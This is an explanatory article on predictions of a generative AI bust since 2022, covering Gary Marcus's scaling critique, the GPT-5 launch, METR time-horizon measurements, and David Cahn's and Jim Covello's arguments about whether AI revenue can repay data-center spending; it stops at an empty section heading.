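# Predictions of a generative AI bust since 2022

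## What does it mean to predict a bust in generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other content on request. It became a mass product after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are on course to spend more than $720 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, nearly three times as much as in 2024, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Throughout this period, critics, economists and investors have predicted that the boom would end badly. Some expect the models to stop improving, some expect the companies never to earn their money back, and some expect a crash in share prices. People often use "bust" or "bubble" for all three, though any one of them could come true without the others.

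### The technology and the money

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that came next. Developers then train the network to answer questions and carry out tasks.

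Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a network's error in predicting text fell in a regular way as these inputs grew, a pattern they called scaling laws. They estimated that the error was proportional to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05, so using ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much computing power again. The extra computing power may still be worth buying, because a small drop in this error can go with a large gain in what a model can do.

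Besides training its models, an AI company must pay for computation on expensive chips each time a model answers a user. Its costs therefore rise with sales far more than those of a company that sells ordinary software.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sells them to hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The hyperscalers put the chips in data centers and rent out the computing power to AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell people and businesses subscriptions and paid access to their models. Google and Meta also build their own models. Eventually, users' payments have to cover the costs of all these companies. Until they do, the cloud companies' other profits and investors' money cover the difference.

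Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of it at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon plans to spend the most of the four, $220 billion for the year, but that includes warehouses.

### Three claims that can come apart

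A prediction of a bust can mean any of the following:

- Technical plateau: models will stop improving in ways that matter.
- Revenue shortfall: AI sales will not repay the money spent on chips and data centers.
- Market bubble: the prices of AI companies' shares and other assets are well above what later earnings can justify, and they will fall.

If models stopped improving, AI companies' revenue would not necessarily fall, because they could keep selling their existing models. They could also stop paying for ever larger training runs. Alternatively, models could keep improving while competition pushes the price of using them down to the cost of running them, leaving nothing to pay for the data centers. Share prices can also fall while revenue grows, either because investors bought shares expecting even faster growth or because interest rates rise and investors move their money elsewhere.

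The word "bubble" is also ambiguous. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2025) gives two common definitions. A bubble can mean that asset prices no longer reflect fundamental value, or that people are investing because of crowd psychology, out of fear of missing out or in the hope of selling to a greater fool. The definition based on prices is easier to apply because nobody publishes figures on investors' motives, but a claim that prices are too high can be confirmed or refuted only afterwards, by later earnings.

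The best-known forecasters make different claims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, argued in the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling might be reaching diminishing returns. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argued in the firm's *AI's $600B Question* that AI revenue was falling far short of what the spending on chips required. Jim Covello, head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, doubted in a June 2024 report from the bank that the technology could solve problems valuable enough to justify its cost. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, predicted in the same report that AI would add little to productivity over the next ten years. Ed Zitron, a writer and publicist, predicts that the whole business will collapse. "I do not think this is a real industry," he has written, in a line that Longreads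 (2025) reprinted from a *Wired* profile.

Acemoglu's forecast fits the scheme least well because it concerns the whole economy and bears only indirectly on AI companies' revenue. A company can earn a lot from a product that barely raises national productivity.

Marcus's essay appeared on March 10, 2022, more than eight months before ChatGPT, when the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3 and the spending boom had not begun. Marcus warned that tens of billions of dollars could be wasted, but that warning was about driverless cars, and the essay did not forecast a generative AI crash.

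Cahn is optimistic about the technology. He expects AI to create a huge amount of economic value, and expects the harm from overspending to fall "primarily to investors". Investors have lost money by overspending on valuable technologies before.

### What past busts looked like

The usual example is the British Railway Mania, which the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2012) dates from 1844 to 1849 in *Charles Mackay’s own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*. He estimates that the total spent on construction, land and lawyers, adjusted for the size of the economy, was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the United States. Almost all of it came from individual investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. The enthusiasts were right about the technology. Britain got the best transport system in the world, and its network kept growing until about 1920. But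 *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that although the railways were an honor to the age, "commercially, they are great failures." The lines had cost more to build and run than their promoters expected, demand was lower, and the shareholders faced ruin.

This was not simply bad luck. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that investors at the time had access to trustworthy figures showing there would not be enough demand.

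Railway shares peaked in mid-1845 and then fell fairly steadily for about four years, but spending on construction kept rising until 1847 as companies called in the remaining money shareholders had pledged. Record spending on AI data centers is therefore poor evidence that there is no bubble.

Cisco's history in the dot-com crash shows the difference between revenue and share prices more clearly. Cisco makes the routers and switches that carry internet traffic. The stock market valued it at more than $500 billion in March 2000 and at about $60 billion in October 2002, a fall of almost 90%. The internet survived the crash, and Cisco remained a large and profitable company, but its shares took nearly 26 years to regain their old high, in December 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *Critical infrastructure for the AI era*).

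A technology can create a lot of value without enriching its investors, partly because competitors copy good ideas and customers get the benefit in lower prices. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the United States captured 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, and the rest went to everyone else. If AI is similar, it could be very good for society and still be a terrible investment.

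Cahn, though, thinks the railway comparison is too kind to AI investors. Whoever owns the tracks between two cities has some power to set prices, while many firms rent out much the same computing power by the hour. Chips also lose value as better ones arrive. But Odlyzko's research shows that manias do not always end in losses. An earlier British railway mania, in the 1830s, drew in about £70 million, and investors who held on through the early collapse in prices did better than they would have with government bonds.

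An AI winter differs from a crash in that money and interest leave the research field itself, often for years. Histories of the field usually describe two. The first came in the 1970s, when government funders in Britain and the United States cut their support, in Britain after a scathing report by the mathematician James Lighthill. The second came in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems (programs that applied rules taken from human specialists) collapsed and the US military's research agency also lost interest.

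The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the earlier of these winters. In his *Communications of the ACM* column *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, he shows that membership of a leading society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, which is hard to reconcile with a dormant field. He does not dispute the downturn of the late 1980s. In a later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, he describes a two-decade slump, with published references to artificial intelligence down by more than two-thirds from their peak by 2010. Share prices can halve within months without disrupting laboratories' work, and a winter need not involve the stock market much, since governments had paid for a good part of the 1980s boom.

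### What makes a prediction checkable

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) complained that high-status pundits make dramatic statements without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. The forecasting tournaments he helped to run require all three. A checkable prediction of an AI bust needs a date, a threshold (such as a 30% fall in a named share index) and a numerical probability, because people interpret verbal probabilities differently. When Good Judgment, a forecasting firm that Tetlock co-founded, asked people what probability they would attach to "a fair chance", their answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

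The prediction "It will burst eventually" has none of the three. No evidence could ever count against it, because whoever made it can always reply that the crash is still to come. It is also nearly uninformative, because shares in almost every industry fall sharply at some point. It isn't much use to an investor either. Suppose a share goes from $100 to $300 and then loses half its value. Someone who sold at $100 because they expected a crash was right about the crash, but would have been better off keeping the share, which is still worth $150.

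A bet from May 2025 is a good example of the alternative, and of how difficult it is. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025), Remmelt and Abramovitch agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and receive $25,000 if there was one. At those odds Remmelt breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5,000/30,000, or one in six. They defined a crash as at least two of these three events:

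- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt put the chance at roughly 25%, and Abramovitch put it at about 4%. Less than two weeks later, Remmelt had lowered his estimate to 12.5%, which made the bet a losing one by his own estimate.

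All of these thresholds measure revenue. But the crash Remmelt found most plausible was one in which investors pulled back while most customers kept paying, and that could happen without meeting any of the thresholds. The two had discussed measures of investment, including Anthropic's valuation, but each had drawbacks, so they compromised on revenue. The bet about a "market crash" therefore tests an extreme version of the revenue claim and gives little evidence about whether there is a market bubble.

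The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a question proposed by a user in March 2025, is more directly about share prices. It has a date, November 2026, and a threshold, a fall of 30% or more in "relevant equities such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc." But the "etc." leaves the list open, Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, and the question gives no starting level from which to measure the fall. People could therefore reasonably disagree about the answer even when looking at the same prices.

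A forecast with a probability and a clear outcome can be scored. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the bet ends without a crash, Remmelt's original 25% scores 0.0625 and Abramovitch's 4% scores 0.0016. If there is a crash, they score 0.5625 and 0.9216. It takes many forecasts to distinguish skill from luck, because even events correctly given a 25% probability should happen a quarter of the time.

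Few of the famous predictions of an AI bust are stated in a form that allows this. Marcus wrote in 2022 that "we may already be running into scaling limits", without giving a date or a threshold. He later told *Communications of the ACM* that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. That is a different claim, because models could improve for many years without reaching general intelligence. When an interviewer asked Zitron why he was so sure of a collapse, he answered "I feel it in my soul," Longreads reports. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu found some predictions he could check, but judged most of the others he came across either impossible to falsify or not yet due. Cahn put a dollar figure on the revenue he thought was missing, but set no deadline for it to appear.

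## Did deep learning hit a wall, as Gary Marcus argued?

Deep learning, the method behind every LLM, trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. The title of Marcus's 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, became shorthand for the claim that this method had stopped producing progress. The essay's argument is more qualified than its title, and much of the later dispute is about whether to judge Marcus by the argument or the title.

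### The argument of 2022

In his Nautilus essay, Marcus disputed that scaling laws imply ever better AI. Kaplan and colleagues had tracked a network's error in predicting text, and Marcus first objected that a lower error does not amount to comprehension. As an example, he cited a test of GPT-3 that he ran with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They gave the model a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and can't smell the result. GPT-3 continued: "drink it. You are now dead." The continuation is fluent and suits the story's ominous tone, but grape juice is harmless.

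Marcus also argued that scaling laws are only observed trends. Moore's law, the long-running trend in the production of computer chips, held for decades and then arguably slowed, and scaling laws might do the same. Few people dispute this, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same comparison in late 2024. But the comparison doesn't show when the scaling trend will end.

Marcus cited recent research from DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, which had found that scaling began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning, common sense and toxicity. He also cited a Google paper that had found larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. He concluded that deep learning "may" already be running into limits and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns."

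The last step in Marcus's argument was his remedy, symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols that stand for things. The rule x = y + 2 works for every value of y, including values nobody has tried. Marcus thinks neural networks are bad at learning such rules. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he told Hoffmann about a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. They handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate well between examples they have seen but extrapolate badly beyond them.

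Marcus wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules, not a return to rules alone. He cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. He also cited a 2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time.

### The first replies

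Sam Altman and Yann LeCun both replied to Marcus's essay without addressing its argument. About a month after it appeared, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known reply, a joke: "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that deep learning was not hitting a wall and that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either.

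The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that Marcus had published lists of things earlier GPT models got wrong, and that later versions soon got most of them right. Marcus granted that any given question was now more likely to get a correct answer, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. The disagreement is hard to settle because critics can always find new failures after developers fix the old ones. How often models fail on new questions is better evidence than a list of failures or fixes.

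OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It was clearly better than GPT-3, and a reader commenting on Marcus's newsletter concluded that deep learning had not hit a wall in 2022. Marcus reviewed his essay in March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", naming GPT-4 among other systems, but said the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence. He went through its claims and marked most of them "still true". Apart from updating the examples, he would only soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions is not progress in all.

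### Diminishing returns and reasoning models

The dispute resumed in November 2024. TechCentral's *Trouble ahead?* (2024) carried an agency report that a large new OpenAI model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes after an initial round of training. The investor Marc Andreessen said that adding chips was no longer bringing matching gains in intelligence, and Marcus announced in *CONFIRMED* that scaling was running out. On November 14 Altman responded that "there is no wall", a line O'Toole (2024) nominated as quotation of the year in *AI Quotation of the Year*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw no evidence of leveling off but said progress could stop at any time, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*.

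The scaling laws had described diminishing returns from the beginning, so the phrase was a poor summary of the dispute. People disagreed about whether the next tenfold increase in computing power would still improve models enough to be worth its price.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a lukewarm reception. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested whether GPT-4.5 had broken the scaling trend. He estimated how benchmark scores rise with computing power, using the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. He then extrapolated from GPT-4 to a model trained with ten times as much computing power. GPT-4.5 roughly matched or beat the predicted scores. Scaling still worked, but there were now cheaper ways to improve a model.

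The main one was reinforcement learning. The training described earlier, on huge amounts of text, is called pre-training, and whatever follows it is post-training. To make a reasoning model, developers have a pre-trained model write out long working before it answers, often on mathematics or programming problems where software can check the result. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of working that led to correct answers. Such a model can also improve its answers by using more computing power on each question. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Noam Brown, a researcher there, called it "a new scaling paradigm", as Fortune (2025) reported.

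Marcus agreed that this was the next big thing. But in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he argued that everyone was demonstrating it on mathematics and code because developers can generate vast amounts of verified data there. He thought it was unlikely to work as well on open-ended problems. This was a better prediction than anything in the 2022 essay, because he specified where progress should be slow.

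### GPT-5

OpenAI had set high expectations for GPT-5. In January 2025, Altman wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Before the model launched on August 7, he posted a picture from a Star Wars film, which readers took as a reference to the Death Star. On launch day, he compared using the model to talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Each earlier GPT generation had looked like a major advance, and some users expected this one to be AGI.

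Marcus, in *GPT-5*, called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Within hours, people had found errors in OpenAI's demonstration of the physics of lift. The model also broke the rules of chess and mislabeled the parts of a bicycle. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reported that it scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 16%. The article also noted that OpenAI had published misleading graphs of the model's performance. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour.

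Others agreed with much of this. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found GPT-5 slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others, and reported that more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back the older GPT-4o. Some of the disappointment had less to do with the technology. GPT-5 was a family of models with a router that chose one for each question, and the management scholar Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison (2025), complained that users sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported that Altman admitted OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch. The disappointment also contributed to a brief scare over AI shares that month.

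Marcus took the launch as vindication. He wrote that progress on some dimensions with none on others was "exactly what it means to hit a wall". He gave more weight to a new study from Arizona State University, which found that the step-by-step reasoning of language models broke down on problems unlike those in their training data, the weakness he had reported in 1998.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, replied that the model was disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations. He had made a prediction beforehand about its time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

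p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Wildeford had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. That was a new record, and close to the existing trend.

The figure describes the difficulty of the tasks. It does not mean that GPT-5 worked alone for two hours or could do half of everything a person does in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are also self-contained and scored by software. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI agent working on a small set of real software jobs,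 where its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed review by a person.

GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, though both sides tended to treat it as one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI probably used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The reason was cost, since by Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train. OpenAI was also in a hurry because competitors were ahead of it at coding.

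Marcus could not fairly cite GPT-5 as proof that scaling up had failed, since OpenAI had not scaled up. Epoch AI found that most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. They still improved a great deal. This and OpenAI's choice suggest that more pre-training had become less worthwhile than the alternatives. Marcus had been saying roughly that, though he had not expected the alternatives to work so well.

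### What models could do by late 2026

If GPT-5 had marked a wall, the models after it should have improved slowly. By December 2025, METR had measured the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *47*, 2026), about twice GPT-5's. In METR's original results, the horizon of leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the results in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human timings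 could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which is what matters for a claim about a wall, changed by less than 10%.

Scores on other tests have changed as much. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page ranks that model first of 136 at its release and 71st of 242 now. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests Marcus had cited against GPT-5, is 96%. GPT-5 gets 22% on the current version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for a later model and credits it with helping to solve long-open mathematical problems. In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning on its own still struggled with arithmetic.

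These results are hard to read as a rate of progress because AI capability has no unit, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark can mean a small improvement or a huge one. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored the same as its predecessor on the main index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but four points higher on Epoch AI's index, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lewis's point counts equally against confident claims of exponential growth and claims of a plateau. The mathematics is better evidence here than any index, because whether a problem has been solved doesn't depend on a unit of capability.

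Models are still unreliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, and its predecessor 65.7%, on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. Even small error rates matter in long jobs. If a model gets each of twenty steps right 97% of the time, and nothing catches its mistakes, it finishes the job correctly only 54% of the time.

Marcus's prediction about open-ended work has held up. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. As he expected, reinforcement learning has brought its largest gains where software can check the answer.

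### Two readings of the claim

On a strong reading, Marcus claimed that progress in deep learning would stall. That claim was false by March 2023, and later evidence has not made it more plausible. METR studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes its estimate as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with no sign of strong diminishing returns. The estimate deserves some caution because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

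The weak reading, that Marcus claimed only that scaling alone would not be enough, is closer to his own account. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* he lists the essay's claims, among them that scale was not everything, that hallucinations (statements a model makes up) and unreliability would persist, and that LLMs would not lead to AGI without a new paradigm. But his critics did not entirely invent the strong reading, because he also announced that diminishing returns were "confirmed", which readers could understandably take to mean that progress was slowing.

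Some people did reject the weak reading. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus can cite a lot of evidence against that claim. He counts systems that look up documents before answering as a borrowing from symbolic AI, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a hybrid. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code also fit his argument. The model proposes an edit or a command, an ordinary program carries it out, and compilers and tests, which follow explicit rules, expose many of the mistakes. The software around a model can also make a large difference to its performance. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the model got those two scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 in different setups.

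The reply is that these systems are still deep learning, trained with more computing power. Compilers and calculators existed long before 2022, and GPT-3 could do little with them. The neural network has changed most since then, and OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets" on pre-training and reinforcement learning. Companies scale reinforcement learning too. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that the computing power used for it could grow tenfold every four months.

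The reply seems mostly right about Marcus's remedy. He asked for systems that reason with explicit symbolic models of the world, but the networks that now solve research-level mathematics problems reason in text they generate and use symbolic tools mainly to check it. If any network that can run a program counts as a hybrid, hardly anyone opposes hybrids. He was right that more pre-training would not be enough, but companies found what to add within about two years and kept scaling. The weak reading therefore gives investors little reason to expect a bust, since a customer paying for working code doesn't need to care which parts of the system are neural.

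## Can AI revenue repay the spending on chips and data centers?

Even if models improve, customers have to spend enough on them to cover the cost of the data centers. How much is enough depends on what the chips cost, how long they last and how much profit each company in the supply chain needs. Cahn's calculation is the best-known attempt to estimate that amount, and it is simple enough to redo with different assumptions.

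### Cahn's sum

Cahn, in *AI’s $200B Question*, began in September 2023 with Nvidia's sales of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. He expected these to reach an annualized $50 billion by the end of the year. He doubled the figure because each dollar spent on a GPU requires roughly another dollar to run it in a data center. He then assumed that the company using the computing power needs a 50% gross margin, so that only half of its revenue goes on computing. That meant doubling again, to $200 billion. If N is Nvidia's annualized revenue and m is the margin, the revenue required is

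R = 2N / (1 − m)

In June 2024 Cahn repeated the calculation for Sequoia Capital with N = $150 billion and got $600 billion. Some readers had challenged the first doubling, but Nvidia gave analysts the same ratio in October 2023.

The 50% margin is easier to dispute. At 30%, the 2024 result falls to 300/0.7, or about $430 billion. But this allows a profit only for the company at the end of the chain. Cahn noted in 2023 that his calculation left out any margin for the cloud companies that own the chips. If a cloud company and its customer each need 30%, the requirement is 300/(0.7 × 0.7), or about $610 billion, close to Cahn's $600 billion. His figure is therefore a reasonable estimate even if 50% is too high for any single company.

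R is lifetime revenue, the total that one year's chips have to bring in before they wear out or become obsolete. Cahn compared it with the AI revenue he could find or imagine. In 2023 he assumed annual AI revenue of about $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for six other companies. He thought these figures were extremely generous, but they still left a $125 billion shortfall. In 2024, similar assumptions left a shortfall he called a "$500B hole".

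This subtraction compares one year's revenue with a requirement spread over several years, which is right only if spending stays level for long enough. If chips last five years, each year's chips must bring in $120 billion a year, and the total required reaches $600 billion a year once five years' worth are running. Early in a boom, when companies have installed only a year or two's worth, the required revenue is much smaller. The $500 billion was a fair estimate of how far revenue eventually had to rise, but it overstated the shortfall in 2024.

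Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, denied that there was a hole. According to Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*, he argued that AI would become part of every product that contains software, so the industry could spread $50 billion of GPU spending over the $5 trillion the world spends on information technology each year. The GPU spending is 1% of that total, and Cahn's $200 billion is 4%. The argument was reasonable in 2023, but it depends on the scale of the spending, and Cahn's figure for 2026 is 30% of the same $5 trillion.

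Other critics compared AI data centers to railways, but Cahn rejected the comparison because owners of AI chips have little power to set prices. He compared them to airlines instead. When fixed costs are high and each extra sale costs little, competition almost always pushes prices down to the cost of that extra sale unless a few firms control the market. A few firms came to control ordinary cloud computing, but new firms kept entering AI computing.

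Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, brought the sum up to date in July. Dividing his totals by four gives the Nvidia revenue behind each of them:

| Date of estimate | Implied Nvidia annualized revenue | Lifetime revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion |

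Together, these come to roughly $3 trillion. Press accounts have confused the spending with the revenue required to repay it. Fernholz's TechCrunch article, *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, described the $1.5 trillion as infrastructure spending, though the spending is about half that. Cahn also reached $1.5 trillion by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026. He thinks the calculation based on Nvidia's sales will increasingly underestimate the required revenue, because companies also buy other firms' AI chips and memory prices have soared.

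### Chip demand and the value of older chips

Cahn also predicted in 2024 that Nvidia's newly announced B100 would bring "a final surge in demand" for the company's chips. The B100 offered 2.5 times the performance of Nvidia's H100 for 25% more money. His own later figures show that the surge was not final. The Nvidia revenue implied by his estimates rose by 150% between June 2024 and July 2026, and he wrote that growth in spending had picked up again in 2026 because of AI agents that can work on long tasks.

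He also predicted that older chips would lose value faster than buyers expected. A B100 does 2.5 times the work of an H100 and costs 1.25 times as much, so once B100s are freely available, nobody should pay more than half the original price for an H100. Electricity costs would reduce the H100's value further.

But this works only if the new chips are freely available. During a shortage, customers will rent whatever they can get, and there seems to have been a shortage in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic attributed its operating loss that quarter mainly to computing power bought on short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. In a glut, a company could usually rent at short notice for less than it had agreed to pay years earlier. However,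 a July TechCrunch article, summarized in the newsletter that carried Fernholz's piece, described GPU prices as falling while supply broadened. Neither account gives a price for the H100, so the evidence is against a general glut but does not settle how fast older chips have lost value.

### Covello's trillion-dollar problem

Covello doubted that customers had a good reason to provide the revenue Cahn was looking for. *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), published for Goldman Sachs, includes interviews with Covello and Acemoglu, and the views of Covello's colleagues who disagreed with both. Goldman expected the buildout to cost more than $1 trillion over several years, and Covello asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He thought AI was replacing low-wage work with extremely expensive machinery, whereas earlier technologies had replaced expensive things with cheap ones. Amazon, for example,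 could undercut bookshops from the start because it didn't have to pay for shops.

His best evidence was Goldman's own finding that AI could update historical data in its models of companies faster than staff could, but at six times the cost. The cost of using AI for that task would have to fall by more than 83% before it saved any money, leaving aside the value of the time saved.

Covello did not expect such a fall. He argued that chips had become cheaper in the past because competitors such as AMD forced Intel to cut prices, and Nvidia had no comparable rival. Over twenty years, ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, had raised its prices from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions in some cases. Kash Rangan, who covers software companies at Goldman, cited a case in which costs did fall. A Sun Microsystems server cost $64,000 in 1997, and within three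 years cheaper chips and free software could do the same work for a fiftieth of the price. Covello replied that AI needs far more chips than the internet had needed of those servers.

Since then, both have been partly right. Cahn reports that shortages and construction costs have sharply raised the revenue needed for each gigawatt of data center capacity. But AI companies have been cutting prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, though its total revenue still grew by $5.4 billion.

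Covello also argued that savings from AI would not make its users more profitable, because their competitors would make the same savings and cut prices. This is a good reason not to expect higher profits at companies that use AI, but a weaker reason to expect low revenue at companies that sell it, since a business that must keep up with its competitors still has to pay for the tools.

He nevertheless advised clients to stay invested in the companies benefiting from the buildout: chipmakers first, then utilities, then hyperscalers. Big technology companies felt they had no choice but to spend, and bubbles can take a long time to burst. Investors could therefore profit from his advice even if he was right that the spending would never pay off.

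Rangan and Eric Sheridan, who covers internet companies, defended the spending. Sheridan thought the dollar totals were misleading because the technology industry was spending about the same share of its revenue as in earlier investment cycles. Cloud companies were putting a little over 30% of their cloud revenue into capital expenditure. The largest companies' spending has nearly tripled since 2024, so this comparison still holds only if revenue has kept pace. Rangan added that established companies with cheap capital and huge customer bases were leading this boom, whereas weak newcomers had led the one in the late 1990s. He expected infrastructure to come first and applications last. Sheridan said he would worry more if widely used consumer applications failed to appear within 6 to 18 months. Later in 2024 he told Goldman Sachs that there had been no "unlock moment" yet for consumers or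 businesses.

Covello set a similar deadline. He guessed that if important uses did not "start to become more apparent in the next 12-18 months", then "investor enthusiasm may begin to fade". That put the deadline between June and December 2025. Accounts of this prediction have since changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’*, gives 18 months to two years and treats it as an estimate of when the spending would pay off.

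Important uses did eventually appear. In December 2025 Cahn, in *AI in 2026*, named "two killer apps", ChatGPT and coding, and expected each to approach or pass $10 billion in revenue that year. Strictly, this leaves Covello's prediction untested, because he only predicted what might happen if important uses failed to appear. But his judgments about AI's abilities have held up much less well than his doubts about cost. He had said that AI was nowhere near good enough even for basic summaries, and he struggled to believe it would ever have the reasoning needed to replace much human work.

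### Acemoglu's 0.9% and Briggs's 6.1%

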